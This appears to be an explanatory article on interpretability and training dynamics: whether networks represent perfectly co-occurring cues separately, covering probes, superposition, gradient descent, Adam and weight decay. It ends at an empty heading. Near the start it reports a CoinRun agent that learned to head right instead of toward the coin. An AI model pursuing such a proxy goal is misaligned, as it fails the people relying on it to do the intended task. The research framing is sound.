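# Whether neural networks form separate representations of cues that always occur together in training

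## What does it mean for a network to keep two co-occurring cues separate?

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of training examples. If two properties always occur together in those examples, either one will serve equally well as a guide to the right output. The network may then form two internal representations, or one that covers both. Finding out which is a task for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. The difference can also affect how the network responds to an input that has only one of the properties.

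The video game CoinRun is a simple example. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and receives rewards. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin gets the same reward as one that simply heads right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express these goals as two reward functions, "get the coin" and "go to the right", which are equal on every training level and differ only once someone moves the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin, and their trained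 agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

That behaviour doesn't show what the network represents internally. The network may have no representation of coins as distinct from the end of the level, or it may have a good coin detector that the part that picks the actions does not use. Both networks would play the same way, but only the second has a coin detector that a repair could connect to the part that picks the actions.

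### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A cue is any property of the input, such as a colour or the presence of a coin, that a network could use to decide its output. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. If a layer has only two activations, each input corresponds to a point on a plane. Suppose a coin in the input shifts that point one unit east, and the wall at the end of a game level shifts it one unit north. East is then the coin's direction, and we can tell whether there is a coin by measuring how far east the point lies.

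A feature is a property that a layer encodes in a way like this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the size of its feature. They think that networks mostly work this way, but they present this as a well-supported hypothesis and admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so their activations can't be drawn on paper, but the same definition applies.

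Now suppose the coin and the wall always appear together in training. The point is then only ever at the origin, when both are absent, or one unit east and one unit north of it, when both are present. A second network, in which the coin and the wall each shift the point half a unit east and half a unit north, puts its points in the same two places. The networks differ only on decoupled inputs, which contain one cue without the other or combine the two in a way that never occurred in training. The first network puts the point due east for a coin without a wall and due north for a wall without a coin. The second network puts it in the same spot in both cases. Its cues are merged, meaning that the layer produces the same activations whichever one is present.

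We can also describe this distinction using the difference direction, the direction in which an input or activation moves when one cue increases and the other decreases by the same amount. Increasing coin and decreasing wall equally moves the point south-east in the first network but doesn't move it in the second.

A third possibility is easy to confuse with merging. A network could let the coin alone shift the point one unit east and one unit north, and give the wall no effect. This network also matches the others on every training input, but it has dropped a cue and still represents a coin without a wall differently from a wall without a coin.

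Researchers don't know a trained network's directions beforehand, so they have to look for them. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's activations to test whether a particular property can be read from them. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It doesn't require choosing a property in advance, and researchers hope that each unit will match one feature. In an internal edit, the researcher changes the activations while the network runs, by adding a direction, removing one or swapping in activations from another input, and checks whether the output changes.

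*Understanding RL Vision* shows what interference can add. The researchers found directions for objects in a network trained on the coin game, then altered its weights to blind it to buzzsaws, one of the hazards. (Weights are the numbers that stay fixed after training, so this is closely related to an internal edit.) Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of 10,000 levels, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the figure was 32.20%, so the network had some other way of detecting buzzsaws that the direction did not cover.

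All of these tools are harder to use when the directions for different features overlap, which is called superposition. A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, but networks seem to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions, and overlap lets them do so. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart on the sheet of paper. If only one feature is active, at size 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give minus one half. This effect of one active feature on the reading of another is called interference, and here a step that turns negative numbers into zero removes it completely. But if all three features are active at the same size, the arrows cancel and the point sits at the origin,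 as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, complain that most work on superposition has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features, and argue that the resulting picture is incomplete for realistic data. Overlap also makes editing less clean, since, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out, a change to one feature inevitably disturbs the others that share its directions.

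### Ways for cues to occur together

Papers use the word "correlated" for situations that give a network very different amounts to learn from. Elhage and colleagues have in mind bundles such as fur, ears and eyes, which an image classifier would meet together in pictures of animals. In their artificial data, a single random draw decides whether all the features in a bundle are zero. If they are not, each takes its own value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A short calculation shows that the correlation coefficient between two of these co-activating features can never exceed 0.75, however rarely the bundle appears. Almost every example in which they are on has more of one than of the other, which gives the network plenty of evidence that they are separate features.

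When two cues are perfectly correlated, the training inputs can't show which one determines the label, because the value of one fixes the value of the other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The goal was always yellow and always a line, so more mazes of this kind could not have shown whether its colour or its shape mattered. The same problem can arise with more values and more cues. Suppose every square in a set of pictures is red, every circle blue and every triangle green, and each kind of picture has its own label. In a table of shapes against colours, only the three cells on the diagonal contain pictures, and the other six would be decoupled inputs. A training set like this, in which several cues always vary together so that each alone predicts the label perfectly, is called a diagonal dataset.

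Suppose two cues agree in 95% of cases and each is present half the time. Their correlation coefficient is 0.9, but a training set of a million examples has 50,000 in which they disagree, and a network that relies on the wrong cue will keep getting those examples wrong. Some versions of the coin game have cues like this. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in just 2% of levels, and a separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), let it appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. In both cases the agents coped far better with coins in new places.

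In the coin game, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin coincide over a whole level, but the network receives only one image at a time. In the game as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, each image is 64 by 64 pixels and centred on the agent, and even an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. For much of that time the coin is out of view, though the agent should already be moving right. Their agent for this game also had no memory, so it had to choose each action from the current image alone. The coin's presence in an image is therefore far from perfectly correlated with whether the agent should move right, and the network has some reason to register the coin when it comes into view. The coin and the wall beside it are much more strongly correlated.

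Two cues may also always occur together in only one phase of training. Many networks train first on a broad collection of data and then, in a shorter phase called fine-tuning, on a narrow one. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took a vision model that had learned from ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it to count objects in 1,000 synthetic images. Every object in these images is black and everything else is empty, so "black" and "part of an object" are perfectly correlated. They were not perfectly correlated in the photographs, and any distinction the model had learned between them was in place before fine-tuning began.

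### What "separate" can mean

The weakest criterion is that the layer responds differently to the two cues on decoupled inputs, so that a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin produce different activations. A stronger criterion is that a probe can read each cue from the activations, regardless of whether the other is present. A third is that later layers use the cues differently, so that changing the coin part of the activations affects the output differently from changing the wall part.

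Merged cues fail all of these tests. When two cues produce identical activations in a layer, a probe of that layer can't tell them apart, and neither can later layers unless some connection carries the input around it. But failing the tests doesn't show that the cues are merged.

The network that dropped the wall shows that a layer can respond differently to two cues even when a probe can't read both from it. A coin alone puts the point one unit east and one unit north, and a wall alone puts it at the origin. The point is also at the origin when neither cue is present, so no probe could tell whether the wall is there.

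A poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a layer has merged two cues, because the probe may be unable to read a distinction that the layer makes. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features that share a single number, one pushing it up by 1 and the other down by 1. On their own, the features give activations of +1 and −1, the two extremes. Yet the best linear probe, which can only scale and shift the number, accounts for just half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A nonlinear probe that treats positive and negative values separately accounts for about 95% of the variation if each feature is on 5% of the time. It errs only when both features are on and cancel out.

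A probe can recover a cue from a network's activations even if the network does not use that cue. Huang and Chang's experiments show this most clearly. Their model splits an image into patches and keeps a set of activations (a token) for each. They trained linear probes to read the number of objects from single tokens. They also used activation patching, which copies a token's activations at some layer from a run on one image into a run on another and lets the remaining layers finish. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying the token of an object that appeared in both images from a two-object run into a one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2.

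This middle-layer result is a little less strange than it sounds. With three or four objects, patching moved the answer towards the right count but often didn't reach it, which suggests that the tokens held a rough count that the probes scored badly because they were trained on exact numbers. The experiments also patch only one or a few tokens at a time in one small model, so they show that the model doesn't use a given token, not that it doesn't use the whole layer. They also test a single quantity, with no second cue tied to it. They do show that whether a probe can read information from a network and whether the network uses that information have to be tested separately.

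Studies of language models give similar evidence. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined what a model infers about its conversation partner's expertise. A probe read this attribute best at layer 8, where edits had no effect, and edits began to have an effect only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into the units of a sparse autoencoder. The units that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting units by both their match and how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by match alone.

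*The Objective Decides* (2026) adds a reason why this might happen. It studies a quantity that stays constant in a physical system, using models trained to predict how the system will develop. A probe could recover this quantity almost perfectly from a model that didn't use it, and the direction that encoded it came into use when the training objective rewarded keeping the quantity constant. When two cues are perfectly correlated, the objective doesn't reward using one over the other. So even if a probe finds the coin in the agent's activations, the agent may be heading for the wall instead.

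## What does gradient descent learn about two inputs that never differ?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If two cues are equal on every example, gradient descent learns the right response to their sum and nothing about their difference. A model with two weights is enough to show why.

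The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs and w1 and w2 are their weights. When gradient descent minimizes the squared error, each example changes w1 by −(step size × error × x1) and w2 by −(step size × error × x2), where the error is the prediction minus the right answer. If x1 and x2 are equal in every example, both weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

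The same argument works for any number of inputs. Each update is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error, so the weights can only move within the span of the data, the set of all sums of multiples of training inputs. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this to show that when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent reaches the one closest to its starting weights, whether each update uses all the examples or a random few.

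If the weights start at zero, the closest perfect fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) extends this to almost all common methods that build their steps only from past gradients, including those with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

### A gap that training leaves alone

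Suppose both inputs and the right answer equal c, and the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1. When c is 1, the prediction is 0.2 and the error is −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.08, to 0.38 and −0.02. The prediction is now 0.36, the error is −0.64, and both weights rise by another 0.064. The error shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3. They add up to 1, as they must to fit the data, but they are still 0.4 apart.

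Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks*, give a formula for this end point, which is the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting weights that lies outside the span of the training inputs. Here the minimum-norm solution is (0.5, 0.5). The starting weights split into a shared part (0.1, 0.1) and a difference part (0.2, −0.2). Training replaces the shared part with the minimum-norm solution and keeps the difference part, so the final weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

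The model outputs 0.7 when only the first cue is present and 0.3 when only the second is. This difference comes only from the model's random initial weights, and a different initialization could have favoured the second cue.

Much of this carries over to larger networks. Each unit in the first layer has its own error signal, computed backwards from the output, and the change in the unit's weights is again that signal multiplied by the inputs. Later nonlinear steps change the signal but not the inputs. So if two cues are two equal inputs, every first-layer unit keeps the initial difference between its weights for them, however many layers follow. Gradient descent alone therefore doesn't merge the cues in that layer. A coin without a wall and a wall without a coin will produce different activations, and the difference will come from the random initial weights.

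The output is less predictable, because later layers can magnify a difference even though nothing in training rewards it. Suppose we multiply the two-weight model's output by a third weight that starts at 1. With small steps, the first two weights end at about 0.63 and 0.23, still 0.4 apart, and the third grows to about 1.16, so the gap between the final output's responses to the two cues rises to about 0.46.

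*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies the nonlinear case with many more inputs. The training data lie in a flat slice of the input space, the weights start at random, and training changes only the first layer. By the argument above, training leaves the random weights for directions outside the slice unchanged. The paper finds that such networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

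### What weight decay does to the gap

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradient has no effect on the gap between the two weights, so weight decay steadily shrinks it. If the fraction is 0.1%, the gap of 0.4 in the example above falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 steps and about 0.003 after 5,000. The sum of the weights stays close to 1, because any fall below 1 creates an error, and the gradient then raises both weights. With a step size of 0.1, the sum settles at about 0.995, and after 5,000 steps the weights are roughly 0.499 and 0.496.

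The same happens in the first layer of a larger network whose cues arrive as two equal numbers. Gradient descent doesn't change the difference between the two cues' weights, and weight decay shrinks it. With enough training, the layer responds in nearly the same way to either cue. If each step shrinks the weights by only 0.001%, the difference takes about 500,000 steps to fall to 0.7% of its initial size.

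This effect has long been known, mostly as a benefit. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay in a linear network suppresses irrelevant components of the weights by selecting the smallest weights that solve the problem. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the part of the weights that gradient descent cannot change a "frozen subspace", and finds that large networks need small starting weights to do well on new data. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested a method that keeps the weights as small as possible. It eventually did as well on new data as a linear model whose frozen weights had been removed by hand.

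The leftover difference is noise when predicting new data of the same kind, so removing it helps those predictions. But it is also the only thing in the layer that distinguishes a coin from a wall, so removing it merges the two cues.

### When one cue is stronger, and when the optimiser is Adam

Cues in real data rarely have the same strength. Suppose the first input is 2c, the second is c, and the correct output is still c. Starting from zero, gradient descent always changes the first weight twice as much as the second, and the weights end at 0.4 and 0.2. When c = 1, the first cue contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the second contributes 0.2. Each cue's contribution is proportional to the square of its strength, because a stronger cue's weight grows faster and is then multiplied by a larger input.

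In a first layer with these proportions, the coin and the wall shift the activations in the same direction, and the coin shifts them four times as far. This difference keeps the two from being fully merged, but a coin at a quarter of its normal strength produces exactly the same activations as a wall.

Most large networks train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In this example, the first weight's gradients are always twice the second's, so the division cancels the difference and both weights take equal steps. They end at 1/3 each, and the cues get credit of 2/3 and 1/3. This is idealised Adam, which leaves out a small constant that the real method adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The earlier argument about equal cues still holds under Adam, because equal gradients still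 give equal steps and the gap of 0.4 stays.

The difference between 0.8 and 2/3 reflects a general result about classification. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, the weights keep growing during training and only their proportions settle. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the boundary with the largest margin relative to the largest single weight, where the margin is how safely the model classifies its hardest example. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the square root of the sum of squared weights. For strengths of 2 and 1, Adam gives weights in the proportion 1:1 and gradient descent gives 2:1, the same splits as before.

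In practice, Adam can fall between its idealised version and gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) keep the small constant in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. Adam behaves like the idealised version while the gradients are much larger than the constant, and takes steps like those of gradient descent once they are much smaller. The boundary takes far longer to change than the steps do. If the step size shrinks with the square root of time, the steps change character after a time that grows only as the square of the logarithm of 1 over the constant, but the boundary needs a time that grows as a power of 1 over the constant. So in a classification task, the credit would stay near 2/3 and 1/3 for a long time, then move slowly towards 0.8 and 0.2.

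The number of examples in each update can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, updating on one example at a time, ends at the same boundary as gradient descent. This would not happen with the two cues here, because their gradients are in the ratio 2:1 in every example.

The network's architecture also affects how credit is split between the cues. In a diagonal linear network, each input passes through its own chain of weights, and the network sums the results only at the end. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that gradient descent in such networks favours solutions that use few inputs. With two weights in each chain and cue strengths of 2 and 1, Vardi's rule would assign all the credit to the stronger cue. All three splits fit the training data equally well.

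### Does Adam learn richer features?

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam on networks with a nonlinear layer. In their artificial data, one class forms a single cluster of points, and the other forms two clusters further to the right, one above and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that also uses height does better. They proved that gradient descent turns every unit towards the horizontal direction, which gives the vertical line. A simplified Adam, which uses only the signs of the gradients, also turns some units towards the diagonals and so learns to use both coordinates. The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.32 percentage points in one experiment.

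The gains were larger on images in which two cues competed. In one test, pictures of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner and pictures of 1 and 2 had a green one, so the patch colour perfectly predicted whether the digit was 0. The researchers then swapped the colours. A network trained with Adam still classified 86% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 66.6% for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few random examples per update. The network trained with Adam had evidently learned more about the digits, although the patch would have been enough to classify the training pictures.

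In another test, each image joined a picture of a digit to a picture of a car or truck. The vehicle always gave the right label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. On the worst-performing group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, using examples in which digit and vehicle were balanced, and accuracy rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. So even the SGD-trained network held much information about vehicles that it was hardly using.

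A network that learns "richer" features may not keep both cues. In a test with 50 binary inputs, a complicated rule on eight of them always gave the label, and a single other input usually matched the label. Retraining the last layer in the same way recovered the complicated rule better from Adam's network than from SGD's (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.51), but the simple input less well (0.36 against 0.78). Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features are not always desirable, and they leave the effect of weight decay to future work. That gap matters for the question of merging, because weight decay removes the difference between equal cues in the calculation above. Which cue a full-sized network relies on also depends on how easy each one is to learn.

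### Cues that differ only occasionally

Suppose two cues each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation coefficient r is just below 1 rather than exactly 1. If the network has to report both cues, it can reduce its error by representing them separately, because a network that merged them could not give different answers when they differ.

Gradient descent learns the response to a direction at a rate proportional to how much the inputs vary along it. If the cues have correlation r, this rate is proportional to 1 + r for their sum and 1 − r for their difference. At r = 0.99, the network therefore learns the difference 199 times more slowly than the sum. At r = 1, the rate for the difference is zero, so the gap stays frozen. Co-activating features are much easier to tell apart because their correlation cannot exceed 0.75. At that limit, the network learns their difference only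 seven times more slowly than their sum.

The slow part is also easy to overlook. At r = 0.99, a network that output the average of the two cues in place of each would leave only 0.5% of the variance unexplained, so its error would look close to zero.

Weight decay can stop the network from finishing the slow part, learning the difference between the cues. With a step size of 0.01 and the same decay of 0.1% a step, the response to the sum settles at about 95% of its correct size. The response to the difference settles at only about 9%, because there the decay is ten times stronger than the pull of the data. Given the first cue alone at size 1, this network outputs about 0.52 for the first cue and 0.43 for the second.

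Adding a layer makes the contrast sharper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, analysed networks with several layers of weights and no nonlinear steps between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the size of the weights in the others. When all the weights start small, learning is slow at first and then speeds up sharply.

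The exact solutions assume uncorrelated inputs, but the starting equations do not, and we can solve those for the two cues. Suppose a two-layer network starts with 0.1% of the correct response to the difference between the cues. By the time a single layer starting from zero has learned 63% of that response, the two-layer network has reached 0.7%. The two-layer network takes about five times as long as the single layer to get halfway.

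With the weight decay from the previous example, the two-layer network never learns the difference between the two cues. The data would make each layer's weights for that difference grow by at most 0.01% a step, but decay shrinks them by 0.1%, so the response to it falls to zero, whereas the single layer kept 9%. The cues merge completely even though they sometimes differ and the network's task is to tell them apart.

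### Shared structure before distinctions

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the same theory to learning about categories. The network is given the name of an item, such as a canary or a salmon, and has to predict its properties. The names are uncorrelated, so the inputs don't slow learning, but some items share most of their properties. The theory breaks the links between items and properties into separate patterns of different strengths. A broad pattern, such as the distinction between animals and plants, is strong because it accounts for many properties, while the distinction between birds and fish is weaker.

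In a two-layer network, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual items. In a single layer, all the patterns take about the same time. So two cues can be slow to separate because they barely differ in the input, which affects a network of any depth, or because they require nearly the same output, which matters only when there is more than one layer.

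Between these stages, the network treats items as more alike than they are. After it has learned what animals have in common but before it has separated birds from fish, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises, then later falls. This temporary merging ends only because the salmon in the training data don't fly. If canaries and salmon had identical properties in the data, the network would have no pattern to learn that separates them.

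Networks do not always learn broad distinctions before fine ones. If items in neighbouring subcategories are strongly unlike each other, the finer distinction is stronger and the network learns it first. Large steps can also reverse the order. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows that SGD with a moderately large step size can overshoot back and forth along the direction in which the data vary most, and fit that direction last. The paper also confirms that SGD never moves in a direction that is missing from the data.

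Saxe and colleagues (2013) also tried a network with a nonlinear step, and it learned in much the same way as the linear one on the single task they tested. They warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The argument about frozen weights applies only when each cue has its own input number and therefore its own weights. Image networks often use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights to one patch of the picture at a time. The relevant span is then that of the patches, not of the whole pictures. If the coin and the wall always appear in the same picture but in different places, some patches show only the coin and others only the wall. The gradient can therefore teach a first-layer unit to respond to one and not the other. When the two reach a later layer together, whether that layer keeps them apart depends on what the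 task rewards.

Colour and shape cause a different problem because they are in the same pixels. When every square in training is red and every circle is blue, a red circle may still lie within the span of the training pictures, because adding and subtracting red squares of many sizes and positions can come close to reproducing it. In a linear model, the response to the red circle then comes from the training data rather than the starting weights, so it doesn't stay at its initial value, and weight decay doesn't simply remove it. Its value depends on the details of the pictures.

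The results about where training ends are also less general than the argument about single steps. Vardi notes that researchers did not yet understand well which solutions gradient descent favours in networks with connections that skip layers, such as the ResNets common in image recognition. The minimum-norm solution is therefore an unreliable predictor of how much such a network will rely on each cue.

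Finally, the cues must be equal in all the data the network ever trains on. If they differ in even a few examples, gradient descent can learn to distinguish them, though only at the slow rate given by the calculation with 1 − r. A network that trained on other data beforehand may already have learned different weights for the two cues. If the cues are equal in the new data, gradient descent preserves this difference in the first layer, but weight decay shrinks it just as it shrinks a random difference.

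## How are features that switch on together arranged when space is short?

A layer with fewer dimensions than features can't give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Training may drop some features, let directions overlap, or give two features the same direction, which merges them. Much of what researchers know about when each happens began with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could read each feature's direction from the weights.

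### The toy model

The input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature's activation density is the fraction of inputs on which it is on. The network multiplies x by a table of weights W to get a shorter list, h = Wx, and this is the layer whose directions we want to know. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network then rebuilds the input from h with the same weights and one adjustable number per feature, the bias b:

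x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important. A network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it is called an autoencoder.

The table WᵀW holds the dot product of every pair of directions. For directions of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reading of feature i is therefore the feature's size times the squared length of its direction, plus the interference from every other active feature, plus the bias. A slightly negative bias removes weak positive interference, but it also shrinks the signal.

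In one experiment, a network had to store five independent features of different importance in two numbers. When all five were always on, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

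Representing two features in opposite directions works well only if they are rarely on together, because they subtract from each other when both are on. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, two independent features are both on in 0.25% of inputs. Two features that always switch on together are both on in 5%, so in opposite directions they would interfere 20 times as often.

### From right angles to a single direction

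Elhage and colleagues first trained networks on two pairs of co-activating features, with two numbers in the layer. The two features in each pair ended up at right angles, and each pointed in the opposite direction to a feature from the other pair. Opposite features subtract from each other when both are on, but this rarely matters here because the two pairs are on at the same time only by chance.

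A larger network had to represent two sets of ten co-activating features in a layer with ten dimensions. The directions within each set were almost at right angles, and the overlap was between the sets. When an input activates only one set, the layer therefore behaves as if it had no superposition. The researchers suggest that if the same holds in real networks, simple tools could be trustworthy on restricted kinds of input, even though the whole network has far more features than dimensions.

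When a network has only two numbers to represent three pairs of features, the pairs cannot all be at right angles to one another. The six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other, 60 degrees apart. Six independent features do not form this hexagon. Some training runs merged a pair, which the researchers attributed in this experiment to training getting stuck, since the merged solution was worse than the hexagon. A network can therefore merge two features even when keeping them separate would reduce its error.

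At higher densities, merging no longer happened by chance. Elhage and colleagues kept the three pairs of features and the two numbers used to represent them, and varied only the density, or how often each pair was on. All six directions stayed distinct up to a density of about 0.05. One pair was merged between about 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs between about 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between about 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the network gave the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps only the directions along which data vary most.

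A merged pair shares one direction, which encodes the sum of the two features, and the network loses their difference completely.

These networks learn in an order similar to that of linear networks, which learn shared structure before distinctions. When the researchers trained a network on six features in two sets of three, with a layer of three numbers, its error dropped in distinct stages. The network first learned something close to the PCA solution and later moved to a better one that used the ReLU. A network whose training stops early may therefore have merged features that it would have separated with more training.

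### Why the sum survives and the difference does not

Most of this order follows from the sizes of the two features, a and b. We can describe the same pair by its normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, and its normalised difference, (a − b)/√2, which measures how far the input lies along the difference direction. This change preserves the total squared size, a² + b².

When the pair is on, the sizes a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a² and b² each average 1/3 and ab averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The mean square of the normalised sum is then (1/3 + 1/3 + 2 × 1/4)/2 = 7/12, which is seven times that of the normalised difference, (1/3 + 1/3 − 2 × 1/4)/2 = 1/12.

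The angle between two features' directions determines how strongly the layer stores the features' sum and difference. For directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared strength is 1 + cos θ for the sum and 1 − cos θ for the difference. At 90 degrees both are 1. At 60 degrees they are 1.5 and 0.5, so the layer stores the sum more strongly but still keeps some of the difference. At zero degrees it stores only the sum. At 180 degrees it stores only the difference, which is the worst choice for features that switch on together, because their sum is larger than their difference.

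Merging a pair therefore gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, on each input where the pair is on. If each direction in the hexagon has a squared length of 0.8 and each bias is −0.1, the error is only about 0.04 when one pair is on alone, including the interference in neighbouring pairs. The hexagon works less well when several pairs are on at once, because their interference adds up and the bias can no longer remove it. Among inputs with at least one pair on, the share with two or more on is 5% at a density of 0.05, 27% at 0.25 and 57% at 0.5. This fits the densities at which the pairs merged.

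All of these experiments used features that shared only their on/off state. If their sizes are also correlated, with coefficient r, the average of ab becomes 1/4 + r/12, and the mean square of the difference becomes (1 − r)/12. At r = 0.9, merging adds an error of only 1/120. At r = 1 the features are exact copies, so the difference is always zero and merging adds no error, however much room the layer has.

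The error then favours neither separate nor merged directions. Suppose both features always have the same size c, and their directions have length L and are separated by an angle θ. The reading of each feature is L²(1 + cos θ)c, so at any angle below 180 degrees the network can rebuild both perfectly by setting L² = 1/(1 + cos θ). The sum of the squared weights, however, falls from 2 at 90 degrees to 4/3 at 60 degrees and 1 when the directions coincide. Weight decay therefore favours merging the directions, as it did in the model with two weights.

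So the first step in the order, placing features at right angles whenever there is room, was found for features that differ on almost every input where either is on. It doesn't imply that a network with plenty of room will represent a coin separately from a wall that always stands beside it.

Two uncorrelated features can also share a direction. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment with the original paper, for a model that stores two independent features in one number and has no bias term. When both features are important and on most of the time, their weights can settle near the same value, about 0.71 each. This follows from the arithmetic above. Two features that are always on are always on together, so their sum has a mean square of 7/12 and their difference 1/12, even though their values are independent. Shared directions are therefore weak evidence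 that two features were correlated in training.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can supply part of the right answer. The account so far has treated interference only as an error that the network has to avoid or filter out.

Their argument starts from the same autoencoder. Leave out the ReLU and the bias for the moment. The reading of feature i is its own size x_i times the squared length of its direction, plus the interference. If the reading misses x_i by an error ε_i, then

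interference on i = (1 − squared length of direction i) × x_i − ε_i

When the reconstruction error is zero, interference supplies the part of the signal that the feature's own direction doesn't. This can happen with short directions if the data vary along no more directions than the layer has dimensions. A linear autoencoder then learns a matrix WᵀW that leaves every training input unchanged.

The simplest case is two features that are exact copies of each other. They share a direction with a squared length of 1/2, so the network's output for each feature is half its own value plus half the other's. This reconstructs training inputs perfectly, but when only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the network outputs 0.5 for both.

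Real data rarely fit exactly into so few directions, but a small number of directions often accounts for most of the variation. The interference is then mostly signal, with some error. Prieto and colleagues point out that the two methods can work together, with correlated features supporting each other while the ReLU and a negative bias remove the remaining false readings.

A network that filters out interference needs directions of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to about d, the number of features it represents. If the network instead projects the data onto the m best directions, where m is the number of activations in the layer, its squared weights add up to exactly m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 activations, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. Weight decay penalises this total, so it pushes even a network with a ReLU towards projection, as does a narrow layer. This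 argument compares two idealised solutions, and the paper doesn't give a complete rule for which one a trained network will learn.

One experiment varied the size of the layer, using artificial data with twelve features arranged in a cycle like the months, where neighbours often come on together. With fewer than six numbers in the layer, the network with a ReLU placed the features in a circle, just as a linear autoencoder did. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter out interference. With twelve, every feature had its own direction and the circle was gone. In the linear solution with two numbers, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to 2, so if the twelve features are alike, each has a squared length of 1/6. A feature then supplies only a sixth of its own reading, and interference from the other features has to supply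 the rest.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why the pairs in the earlier experiments merged into single points, while the features in their own experiments spread out into circles and clusters. In the earlier data, every principal component carries a significant amount of variation, so the data have no low-dimensional structure that a narrow layer could preserve. PCA then maps both members of each pair to the same point.

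### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

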